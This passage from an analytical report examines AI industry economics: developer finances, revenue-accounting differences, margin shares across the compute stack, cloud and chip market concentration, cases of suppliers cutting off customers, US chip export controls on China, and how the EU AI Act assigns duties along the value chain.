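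Money can move quickly from model developers to their compute suppliers, as Anthropic's 2026 results show. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's revenue grew from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, but its operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute at short notice, at much higher prices than under its long-term contracts. It also lost about $600 million of revenue to price cuts and discounts.

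*Anthropic*, a profile by the private research firm Sacra, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at 9.9 billion dollars in the third quarter, or 58 per cent of revenue, up from about 48 per cent in the previous quarter. Sacra points out that a gross margin can't be calculated from this, because the spending covers more than serving customers. But a rise of about ten percentage points in three months is good evidence for the upstream view, at least while compute is scarce.

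Whether Anthropic is profitable depends partly on which costs the analyst leaves out. The third-quarter loss includes about 2 billion dollars of charges for matching employees' donations. Without them, the company would have had an operating margin of about 8 per cent. Anthropic's own adjusted figure, which also excludes pay in shares, is 15 per cent. Most of its net loss of 23.3 billion dollars came from an accounting charge for the rising value of its convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares.

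OpenAI's loss is much larger on any of these measures. *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), from the financial news site 金融界, relays a Wall Street Journal report of an adjusted operating loss of 10.9 billion dollars on 10 billion of revenue in the third quarter. Including 2.6 billion dollars of share-based pay would raise the loss to at least 13.5 billion. Revenue is growing faster than the adjusted loss, which fell from 1.50 dollars per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to 1.09 in the third.

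The two developers' adjusted margins are therefore 124 percentage points apart, although both train leading models and sell chatbots and coding tools. One probable reason is that OpenAI serves far more non-paying users. The gap is a problem for the layer-by-layer view because a single profitability figure for "models" would describe neither company. It also supports Porter's warning against judging a firm by its industry.

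Sacra puts OpenAI's gross margin for 2025 at 33 per cent, but the company still made an operating loss that year. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, puts the loss at 20.9 billion dollars on revenue of 13.1 billion, based on a leaked financial statement that the Financial Times verified. Close to half of OpenAI's total costs of 34 billion dollars went to Microsoft.

Half of 34 billion is 17 billion, so OpenAI probably paid Microsoft more than it received from all its customers. By the definition above, OpenAI's value added was negative. That is a little harsh, since some of the money went to training models that would earn revenue later, and an accountant could treat it as investment. But customers clearly didn't pay for all of Microsoft's sales to OpenAI, and investors covered much of the difference. This supports the network view as well as the upstream one, because Microsoft's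 income from those sales depended on one customer's ability to raise money.

### How OpenAI's revenue changed by 20 billion dollars

In September 2026 news organisations reported that OpenAI had annualised revenue (a recent period's sales projected over a full year) of 70 billion dollars. A few weeks later the Financial Times reported a figure close to 50 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations*. The figures differed because they used different rules for counting sales made through other companies.

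Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, illustrates the revenue accounting rules with the example of a customer who pays 100 dollars for an AI service through a cloud provider. Anthropic records the full 100 dollars as revenue and the cloud provider's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. The 70 billion figure was an attempt to count OpenAI's revenue the way Anthropic does, because investors wanted to compare the two companies.

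Suppose the cloud provider keeps 20 of the 100 dollars and the developer has 60 dollars of other costs:

| | Full sale counted | Developer's share counted |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 80 |
| Cloud provider's cut, as an expense | 20 | 0 |
| Other costs | 60 | 60 |
| Profit | 20 | 20 |
| Profit margin | 20% | 25% |

Both methods give the same profit. They also give the same value added, because value added subtracts what the developer pays the cloud provider. Only revenue and the margin change. Both methods can comply with American accounting rules. The choice depends on whether the developer or the cloud provider controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the service. *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (Axios, 2026) reports that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their contracts.

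Counting only its own share would reduce Anthropic's revenue by about 6 to 10 per cent, according to a source cited by Axios. OpenAI's figure fell by 20 billion out of 70 billion, or 29 per cent. Partners seem to keep a much larger share of what customers spend on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's. This is probably because Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its own cloud, though the published figures don't separate Microsoft from other partners.

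The revision also affects OpenAI's margin. If the same ratio of 70 to 50 applied to the whole third quarter, revenue would have been 14 billion dollars instead of 10 billion. The loss would still be 10.9 billion, but the margin would be −78 per cent rather than −109 per cent. Tables that compare AI companies by revenue or margin should therefore state how each company counts partner sales, but very few do.

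### Testing an investor's estimate of the whole chain

Tomasz Tunguz, a venture capitalist, estimates in *Who Captures the Most Margin in AI?* (2026) that applications, specialist clouds and inference sellers (companies that run models for others and charge for the answers) take 92 per cent of gross profit across the entire chain. If the estimate were right, it would strongly support the view that downstream firms earn most of the money.

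Utilities sell electricity by the kilowatt-hour, clouds rent chips by the hour, and applications often charge per task. Tunguz converts these prices into dollars per year for each watt of computing capacity, and the notes to the estimate give most of them. A data centre's owner pays about 0.80 dollars for power and charges 1.98 dollars in rent. The specialist cloud charges 9 dollars and the inference seller 15. If the application keeps 40 per cent of its price, it must charge 25 dollars to cover the 15 it pays for inference.

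These prices are enough to reproduce the published shares and to add chips, the layer that Tunguz leaves out.

| Layer | Price per watt per year | Kept after paying the layer below | Tunguz's share | Share with equipment separated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 0.80 | 0.80 | 3% | 3% |
| Data centre | 1.98 | 1.18 | 5% | 5% |
| Chips and other equipment | Not included | 4.65 | None | 19% |
| Specialist cloud | 9.00 | 7.02, or 2.37 after equipment | 28% | 9% |
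| Inference seller | 15.00 | 6.00 | 24% | 24% |
| Application | 25.00 | 10.00 | 40% | 40% |

The figure for equipment comes from CoreWeave's third-quarter results, as Tunguz gives them. CoreWeave had revenue of 3.66 billion dollars and depreciation and amortisation of 1.89 billion, which is 52 per cent of revenue. The same percentage of the specialist cloud's 9-dollar price is about 4.65 dollars. The three layers' combined share then falls from 92 to about 73 per cent, and the specialist clouds' share from 28 to 9 per cent.

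Tunguz states that the 28 per cent is before depreciation. But leaving out chips is a strange choice in a chart about who earns the money, because the chip maker has the highest margin in the stack. If two-thirds of the equipment spending went on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia kept 70 per cent of that as gross profit, it would make about 2.17 dollars per watt, nearly as much as the specialist cloud keeps before paying its staff. The two-thirds is a guess, and CoreWeave's depreciation also covers networking equipment and other assets.

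CoreWeave's 62 per cent margin is also before depreciation. After depreciation and other operating costs, its operating profit was 207 million dollars, or about 50 cents per watt per year, which is 2 per cent of the application's price. Its net interest bill was 846 million dollars, about four times its operating profit, so its return on capital was well below the cost of its debt. However, CoreWeave had contracts for more than 4.6 gigawatts of power and was using about 1.7, so some of the debt probably paid for sites that had not yet earned anything.

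Depreciation is an estimate, because nobody knows how long these chips will stay useful. If a cloud company spread the chips' cost over six years but they lasted only four, its true depreciation would be 50% higher than it reported. For CoreWeave, an increase of that size would turn its operating profit of $207 million into a loss of about $740 million.

The application share has a different weakness. Tunguz assumes that applications have a gross margin of 40 per cent, so the result that they take 40 per cent of the total only restates the assumption. With an assumed margin of 20 per cent, the application would charge 18.75 dollars and take 20 per cent. The three layers together would still take 89 per cent, because power and buildings cost only 1.98 dollars in either case. The 92 per cent is therefore fairly robust evidence that electricity and buildings are a small part of the final price,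 but poor evidence that application firms earn the most.

The inference share is somewhat better supported. An inference seller that pays 9 dollars and charges 15 has a gross margin of 40 per cent, not far above the 33 per cent that Sacra reports for OpenAI. But Tunguz assumes that the company only runs a finished model. A company that also trains its own models has to pay for the training out of the remaining 6 dollars, and OpenAI and Anthropic both spent more than they earned in the third quarter. Tunguz acknowledges that the whole estimate has a meaningful margin of error.

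CoreWeave's chief executive told investors that new four- and five-year contracts were moving towards 20 to 25 dollars per watt per year, compared with an average of about 9 dollars across its existing capacity. In the analysis, if capacity cost 20 dollars and the application still charged 25, the application and the inference seller would have only 5 dollars to share, instead of 16. The application would have to charge about 56 dollars for both to keep margins of 40 per cent.

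Newer chips do more work per watt, so the price of an answer should rise by less than these figures suggest. Specialist clouds may also have to pay Nvidia much of the increase. Still, the contracts give upstream suppliers a larger claim on future revenue, and application firms will find out whether customers will pay more for their products.

Some cloud companies are buying businesses in neighbouring layers. CoreWeave paid 1.03 billion dollars for Weights & Biases, whose software helps developers train and test models, and its rival Nebius spent more than 1 billion on four companies in 2026. In Tunguz's view, this vertical integration is already "consolidating margin". The purchases show that cloud companies expect to gain from integration, but there is no evidence of a gain in their accounts yet.

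### What the buyers gain

These figures exclude the benefit that customers keep. In the earlier example of a contract tool, the law firm gained more than all its suppliers together, and the same could be true across AI. Sacra cites the consulting firm PwC, which reported cutting an underwriting process from 10 weeks to 10 days. But PwC also builds Claude into its work for clients, so it has a reason to publicise such results. The time saved also doesn't show how much money the customer kept after paying for the AI.

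More activity doesn't always mean more useful work. For example, a programmer might submit twice as many code changes with AI's help, but could also double the number by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

Suppose AI increases coding activity at a software company by 180 per cent but releases of software by only 30 per cent. The programmers then do more than twice as much coding for each release as before:

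2.8 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 2.2

Some of the extra activity might improve existing software or produce internal tools that nobody releases. But people also have to decide what to build, review and test it, and find users, and AI may speed up those steps less than it speeds up writing code.

AI suppliers mostly charge for use rather than results. Sacra reports that 79 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage-based charges. At the same price per token, an agent that rewrites a function five times brings in more revenue than one that gets it right the first time, although the customer benefits only from the finished function.

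Suppose a programmer costs a company 10,000 dollars a month, and AI lets that programmer finish 30 per cent more useful work, worth 3,000 dollars. If the AI costs 200 dollars a month, the company keeps 2,800 dollars. If the programmer runs agents all day and the bill reaches 3,000 dollars, the entire benefit goes to the supplier, which probably passes much of it on to cloud companies and chip makers. The supplier's revenue is 15 times as high in the second case for the same amount of useful work, so revenue is a poor guide to what customers gain.

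A free program that many people find useful would add little to anyone's revenue, which gives the critical view some support. The simplest version of the downstream view would be hard to defend if coding activity turned out to be rising much faster than the number of finished products, because customers may not keep paying for activity alone, even when they have a close relationship with the seller.

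### What companies would have to disclose

The integration view is the hardest to test with public accounts, because the firms that operate in most layers don't report profits by layer. Frost and colleagues note the same limitation in their market values, which they give for whole firms rather than by layer.

Even a full set of internal accounts might not show which layer of an integrated company earns the profit. Suppose the company sells a chatbot for 100 dollars and spends 40 dollars running its cloud and 30 on its models, leaving a profit of 30 dollars. If the cloud division charges the model division 40 dollars, all of the profit appears in the model division, and if it charges 70 dollars, all of it appears in the cloud division. The company can choose any price in between without changing its total profit. Analysts would need to know the internal price of compute and what an outside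 customer would have paid for the same capacity.

Model developers would also need to report the compute they use to serve customers separately from what they use for training. Together with revenue under both accounting methods, this would show whether their existing products make money. Cloud companies could publish how long they expect chips to last and how much of their revenue comes from companies they have invested in, which would help analysts identify circular investment.

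Some of this information may appear soon. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq in November 2026, so it will have to publish regular accounts (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). OpenAI has delayed any listing until 2027 (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*). For companies such as Google, the most informative figure would be the model business's profit when it pays market prices for compute. A healthy profit at those prices would support the downstream view, while a profit only when the company's own cloud supplied compute at cost would favour the integration view.

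## Does a concentrated layer give its suppliers control?

A supplier can earn high margins without being able to tell its customers what to do. People who think a concentrated layer gives its suppliers control usually cite market share or the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), and economists disagree about how much either figure shows. A more direct test is how quickly customers found a substitute when a supplier cut them off, and what the supplier gained by doing so.

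### Three warnings about concentration figures

Akimitsu gives concentration scores from about 1,150 for models to 10,000 for lithography, and discusses three warnings that economists published in 2019. Steven Berry and colleagues object to inferring market power directly from the number and size of firms, and want each industry studied separately. Carl Shapiro notes that a national figure may not match any market in which buyers choose. A firm can also win a large share by being better, so concentration may rise because competition is working. Chad Syverson points out that findings about market power depend on how a researcher defines and measures it, and that estimates based on company accounts need strong assumptions.

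Invented numbers show the problem with national figures. Ten towns of equal size each have one bakery, so the HHI is 10,000 in every town and 10 × 10² = 1,000 nationally. A chain then opens in all ten towns and takes half the sales. The HHI falls to 5,000 in each town, but the national figure rises to

50² + 10 × 5² = 2,750

Customers have more choice than before, although the national index has almost tripled. Akimitsu cites research suggesting that national concentration also rose in the United States between 1990 and 2014, while local concentration fell.

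Akimitsu replies that this dispute is about how broadly to define a market, and that the answer is clear for layers such as lithography and packaging. Each is a single production step with few or no ready substitutes, so a high score reflects a real bottleneck.

That reply is convincing for ASML's machines, but it means the HHI adds little. If one company makes a machine that nothing can replace, the score is 10,000 by definition. The useful information is that nothing can replace the machine, and that comes from engineering. The reply is less convincing for cloud services and models, where the boundaries are open to argument.

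The index also leaves out time. If a customer needs T months to find a substitute and has stock for S months, the supplier can stop the customer's production for T − S months. A customer that needs 36 months and has stock for 12 is exposed for 24 months. If it needs only three months, the same stock removes the threat, even if the supplier has the whole market.

### Why two cloud figures disagree

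Gambacorta and Shreeti report that the three largest cloud providers hold nearly three-quarters of the global market. That would mean an HHI of at least about 1,875 (3 × 25²), but Akimitsu reports an HHI of 1,410 for the cloud.

The two figures differ because they cover different markets. In their World Commerce Review column, Gambacorta and Shreeti apply the higher figure only to infrastructure as a service. Akimitsu's score is based on Synergy Research Group's wider market, which also includes platform services (ready-made tools for programmers) and private clouds that a provider hosts for one customer. Gartner (2025) publishes each company's share of the narrower market, so readers can calculate the HHI itself rather than only a minimum.

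| Market and period | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | HHI from these three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure only, 2023 | 39.0% | 23.0% | 8.2% | 2,117 |
| Infrastructure only, 2024 | 37.7% | 23.9% | 9.0% | 2,074 |
| Wider market, third quarter of 2025 | 29% | 20% | 13% | 1,410 |
| Wider market, second quarter of 2026 | 28% | 20% | 15% | 1,409 |
| Wider market, third quarter of 2026 | 26% | 19% | 16% | 1,293 |

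The narrower market is above the American threshold of 1,800 and the wider one is below it. For the narrower market, Gartner puts the three companies' combined share for 2023 at about 70 per cent, compared with the BIS paper's 74. This market exceeds the threshold because Amazon's share is large. If the three had split 70 per cent equally, they would have scored only about 1,630.

The figures for the second quarter of 2026 come from Synergy Research Group's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026), which also gives the three companies 67 per cent of public cloud alone. That is four points more than their share of the wider market, in the same quarter and from the same analysts. (The 67 per cent that CRN reported for that quarter is the public-cloud figure.)

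*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google gained three percentage points of market share in the year to the third quarter, while Amazon lost three. The resulting fall in the HHI is uncertain because Synergy rounds its market share figures to whole numbers, which alone could move each score by about 60 points. Even if concentration did fall, an Amazon customer who wants to leave has to rewrite the same software as before.

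The market that matters for AI is narrower than either of these. Gartner (2026) puts spending on infrastructure designed for AI at 21.5 billion dollars in 2025, about a tenth of all infrastructure as a service, and expects 42.3 billion in 2026. CoreWeave has only 2 per cent of Synergy's market, but its revenue of 3.66 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026 equals about a third of the average quarterly spending on AI infrastructure that Gartner expects that year. The revenue and spending figures probably don't use exactly the same definitions, but a ranking of companies by their share of AI computing could still look quite different from the usual list of three.

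### What a share of links measures

The HHI of 540 that Cen and colleagues report for chips and compute is based on the number of links, not on sales. Suppose ten chip companies each have five reported contracts, but one company's contracts are worth nine times as much as all the others combined. An index based on the number of contracts would be 1,000, while one based on revenue would be above 8,100. Cen and colleagues say that weighting by revenue would probably show more concentration.

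Their index also counts buyers. Suppose one chipmaker supplies 100 customers, with one link to each. The chipmaker is at one end of every link, so it has half of all the link ends, and each customer has half of one per cent:

50² + 100 × 0.5² = 2,525

A complete monopoly would therefore score about a quarter of the usual maximum. The network index can show whether the same companies keep appearing in news about AI deals, but it is not evidence that chip buyers have many alternatives.

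### When a model developer cuts off a customer

Windsurf, an AI coding start-up, lost most of its direct access to Anthropic's Claude models in June 2025. Its chief executive said it had less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and an Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf bought some Claude capacity from other companies that host the models, offered Google's Gemini at a discount, and let users connect their own Anthropic accounts.

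Windsurf therefore had a partial substitute within days, though it was worse for users who had chosen Windsurf for Claude. Anthropic kept scarce computing capacity for other customers and avoided supplying a rival. OpenAI's purchase of Windsurf fell through in July, apparently for unrelated reasons. Direct access to Claude returned after another start-up, Cognition, bought Windsurf.

A government is a harder customer to control. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department of Defense within hours. Replacing Claude in working military systems was expected to take much longer than signing a new contract, and the order allowed up to six months for it. Anthropic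 won no concession at that point and faced losing a large customer.

### When a cloud company withdraws service

In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. The Guardian had reported in August that Unit 8200, a military intelligence agency, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. The newspaper later reported that the agency had moved the data within days of the first article and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud.

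If so, the customer had started to leave before Microsoft acted. Microsoft stopped the use of its servers for this purpose, but it probably did not stop the surveillance.

The speed is surprising, given how much analysts stress the cost of leaving a cloud. However, the agency had skilled engineers, and copying stored recordings is simpler than moving live software. OpenAI seems not to have finished its move to Microsoft's cloud after 17 months. How long a cloud company could keep a customer from leaving therefore depends on what the customer runs there, which market share doesn't measure.

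### When China restricts minerals

China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and banned their export to the United States in 2024. Akimitsu reports that the price of gallium outside China then rose sharply. American companies still imported about $15 million of gallium metal in 2025, when the ban was in force for most of the year. China's 99 per cent share is of newly produced, low-purity metal. Importers could presumably still buy purified or recycled gallium elsewhere, or Chinese gallium through a third country.

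Rare earths gave China more leverage. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them and for magnets that contain them, and some car makers had to halt production within weeks. The United States restricted sales of chip-design software to China in May, then lifted the restrictions in July under a deal in which China would approve rare-earth exports. In November the two governments suspended several other restrictions for about a year, including China's ban on gallium exports.

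Tariffs were part of the same negotiations, so nobody can say exactly what the supplier gained from its control of rare earths. Still, this is the clearest case here of a supplier winning a concession, and the concession concerned a layer of the AI stack. The pressure came partly from car factories, which an AI stack diagram would not include.

### What American chip controls cost China

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia wanted to keep selling, but its dominance of the chip market gave control to the American government, and Nvidia lost sales.

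Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI, a research group, compares it with Nvidia in "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia H100s (first shipped in 2022) that would do the same amount of calculation. The figures for 2026 are estimates, and the last three rows compare Huawei's Ascend 950DT with Nvidia's B300.

| | Huawei | Nvidia | Nvidia's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 4 times |
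| Output in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million | 26 times |
| Calculations per second (petaflops, low precision) | 2 | 13.5 | 7 times |
| Memory bandwidth per second | 4 terabytes | 8 terabytes | 2 times |
| Approximate price | 20,000 dollars | 40,000 dollars | Huawei costs half as much |

Huawei can partly compensate by connecting more chips. One of its systems links 384 of them, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack. For work limited by memory speed, the two companies' chips may offer similar value for money. But Nvidia's software is more mature, so its advantage is probably larger than it appears in the table.

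The main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that 750,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026 use slower, more common memory instead. Huawei intends these for processing prompts, which needs less memory traffic than generating answers. Another 510,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in. Only the remaining 240,000, or 16 per cent, use high-bandwidth memory from a Chinese supplier.

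This weakens Akimitsu's reply to the critics. High-bandwidth memory was meant to be a step that users can't work around, but Huawei is working around it for half its chips, with some loss of performance. But Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Much of China's apparent success in replacing foreign parts has therefore relied on stockpiled foreign parts, and the controls may have more effect once the stockpile is gone.

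China's own memory makers are expanding, but this may help less than it seems. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while its advantage in calculation per gigabyte of memory grows from almost 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two gives a gap of roughly 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028 for chips that rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, so China would still have only about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output in 2028.

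Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows this in practice. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) use satellite images to estimate that it has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. They attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia to American export controls. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Horinger's capacity at 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 and 81,000 in August 2026, and projects 141,000 by early 2028.

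The data centre uses Huawei's older 910B and 910C chips. When investigators took a 910C apart, they found processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. Even one of China's largest AI sites is therefore weak evidence that China can manage without foreign suppliers.

Buildings and power seem to be less of a problem for China than chips. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China, against 56 in the United States. These figures cover all data centres, not only those for AI, but they put China at about two-fifths of US capacity, a far smaller gap than in chip output.

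### How China worked around the controls

Chinese companies can also rent the chips they can't buy. Citing the South China Morning Post, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) reports that they have remote access to the equivalent of 1 million H100s in foreign clouds, a figure expected to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The capacity they rent in 2026 is larger than that of all the chips Huawei will make that year. A ban on selling a chip doesn't control who uses it if a cloud company elsewhere can rent it out. But renting leaves Chinese developers exposed, since a foreign government or cloud company could cut off access much faster than anyone could take back a chip.

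DeepSeek has gone further than most in using Chinese hardware. In December 2026 it said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, as TechNode reported in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes a wider shift towards Chinese chips, which are running popular models and beginning to be used for training.

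Training is the harder test, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and badly documented, and predicts that developers will prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. But the delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines that training run alongside leaked remarks about Huawei's systems by DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng. If training at this scale on Chinese chips becomes routine, the controls will still raise China's costs but will no longer be able to stop it from training large models.

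The effect on finished models is much smaller than the effect on chips. Huawei produces less than 4 per cent as much compute as Nvidia, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind the best American ones, and Everlyn and colleagues place China at the frontier. Better algorithms, rented chips and old stock probably explain most of the difference. The shortage may limit how many people China can serve more than it limits the quality of its best model.

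One sign of this is that Huawei has shelved overseas sales of its AI chips because Chinese demand exceeds supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). The controls may therefore protect Nvidia from competition in other countries for now. They also guarantee Huawei customers at home, which gives it money and experience it might not have gained if it had to compete with Nvidia. It's hard to say how much of Huawei's progress the controls caused, since China was developing its own chips well before the AI boom.

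Loosening the controls would greatly increase China's computing power. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. This is plausible because an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, and three million H100-equivalents is more than three times Huawei's output for 2026.

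The same article argues that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 wouldn't bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. That doesn't fit Epoch AI's figures. A hundredfold increase on Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents would be 88 million, so Nvidia would have to grow almost eightfold in a year to be twice as large. The case for a big gap is strong even without this claim.

### Which view the cases favour

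If control came mainly from upstream, customers should take longer to replace suppliers that are further upstream, and broadly they did. Windsurf found a partial substitute for Claude within days, while China has spent four years trying to replace Nvidia's chips and is still far behind. But governments imposed all the upstream restrictions and companies imposed most of the others, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a supplier's layer from the effect of state power. A government could also order a cloud company or a model developer to cut off a whole country, which might be much harder to get around than losing one supplier.

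The layer-by-layer view would be supported if a layer's HHI, a measure of market concentration, predicted how long customers need to replace its suppliers. HHI predicts this roughly correctly for models and chips, but not for gallium, which has one of the highest scores even though a ban didn't stop American imports.

The best evidence for the downstream view would be customers staying with a supplier even though rivals offered similar products. The six months allowed for removing Claude from military systems slightly supports this view, but Windsurf's experience is evidence against it.

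Windsurf's case fits the integration view better. Anthropic sold its own coding tool and had a reason to stop supplying a company that its main rival was about to buy. A developer that only sold access to models would have had less reason to turn the customer away. But computing capacity was scarce at the time, and a single case isn't enough to separate this motive from an ordinary shortage.

Chinese developers' access to rented chips supports the network view. Two developers might face identical export rules, but one with a contract for a data centre in Malaysia could train on Nvidia's best chips while the other waited for Huawei's. A table of layers would put both developers in the same position.

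Supporters of the critical view would ask who is harmed by this substitution. Cottier and Bye found that villages in Horinger had been demolished to make room for the data centres. The former residents had no part in the dispute over chips, and neither the HHI nor a count of H100-equivalents measures their losses.

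## Can legal duties be assigned by layer?

A company that builds on another firm's model usually can't see how the model works, so lawmakers have to decide which of the two firms must test the product, correct its faults and answer for any harm. They could give each layer its own duties. The AI Act comes close to this, but it assigns duties by what a firm does with an AI system, which doesn't always match the firm's layer.

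### The case for dividing duties

The argument for dividing duties is that firms should be responsible for what they know and can change. With a hiring tool, the model's developer knows which data it used and can retrain the model. The tool maker decides how the tool scores applicants, and the employer sees who applies and who gets an interview. If only one of these firms were responsible, it would have to correct faults it couldn't find.

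Dividing duties can also save money. If 500 companies build products on one model and each runs a thorough test of the model for 200,000 euros, they spend 100 million euros between them. The developer could instead run the test once and share the results. It couldn't test all 500 products, however, so each company would still have to check its own. Lawmakers can then be stricter about a hiring tool than about a recipe app that uses the same model.

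*Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Engler and Renda, 2022) starts from the same idea. It defines the AI value chain as an organisational process in order to identify which organisation is "best placed" to meet each legal requirement. The definition suits this purpose, even if Lorente is right that it explains little about value.

The 2021 draft of the Act assumed that one provider builds a system and one user runs it. Engler and Renda compared this with seven common arrangements:

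| Arrangement | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A firm builds a system for its own use | Software that gives warehouse workers their tasks | Little, since one firm has both roles |
| A contractor builds a system for a client | Fraud detection for a bank | The client is responsible but may not understand the system |
| A firm sells access but not the system itself | A facial recognition app | A customer may put a general model to a high-risk use |
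| A vendor sells code that the customer trains | Software that sets college tuition prices | Neither firm controls both code and data |
| A product keeps learning after the sale | A robotic arm | The customer's data may change how it works |
| One firm fine-tunes another's model | An insurance chatbot | Either firm or both may be responsible |
| One firm combines several systems | Software that monitors exams | The firm may answer for parts it didn't build |

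The tuition software is the hardest case. The vendor never sees a college's data, and the college has limited access to the vendor's code. Neither can check the finished system alone, so a contract would have to require them to cooperate.

The draft also gave firms a reason to choose one business model over another. A company that sold a fraud detector as a product was a provider, but a contractor that built the same detector for a bank was not. Firms that only collected data had no direct duties in any of the seven arrangements.

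Engler and Renda wanted the law to discourage companies from building high-risk systems on general models that they could access only through a software interface. The final Act permits this and relies on suppliers to share information.

### The law as of December 2026

The Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education and credit assessment, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Most duties fall on three kinds of firm:

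- Providers of general-purpose models must document them and tell system providers about their capabilities and limitations, as the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains.
- Providers of high-risk systems have the most to do. They must manage risks, check their training data, test for accuracy and security, and keep records. Before selling a system they must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that it meets the requirements, and afterwards they must monitor how it performs.
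- Deployers, the organisations that use a system professionally, must follow the provider's instructions, have competent people oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs.

The Act has no category for chip makers or cloud companies. It applies to them only if they take on one of these roles or supply something to a high-risk system.

A firm's role can change, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, lists three ways for a firm to become the provider of a high-risk system. It can put its own name on an existing high-risk system, although a contract may then divide the duties differently. It can substantially modify a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards. It can also change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

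When this happens, the original provider is no longer the provider of that system but must help the new one. Since the July 2026 amendment, this help has explicitly included technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider does not have to help if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

The exception could be hard on small companies. A shop that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. If the chatbot's terms forbid this use, the shop would have all of a provider's duties but no right under Article 25 to the developer's help. Still, it would be odd to make a developer support a use it had prohibited.

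Different rules apply to a firm that modifies a general-purpose model. The Act doesn't specify how much modification creates a new model, but European Commission guidelines set a threshold, according to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). A firm becomes a model provider if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. Fine-tuning with 3 × 10²¹ operations, a ten-thousandth of the original, would fall far below it. Even above the threshold, according to CMS, the firm has duties only for its modification, such as documenting the data it added.

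The test is practical because regulators can count compute, but compute doesn't measure how much a model's behaviour has changed. The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* are not legally binding, though they show how the Commission intends to enforce the AI Act.

The duties begin at different times. The Commission has been able to enforce model providers' duties since 2 August 2026, although models on the market before August 2025 have another year. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, which were also due to begin in August 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Sensitive uses include employment, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes. In December 2026, the developer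 of a new model therefore has enforceable duties under the Act, while a company that turns the model into a hiring tool doesn't yet have a high-risk provider's duties.

Some hiring tools may be exempt from these duties for longer. If a provider lawfully puts a tool on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling that tool without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The regulation doesn't specify whether an update from the model's developer counts as a design change if the provider's own code stays the same.

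### A hiring tool that discriminates

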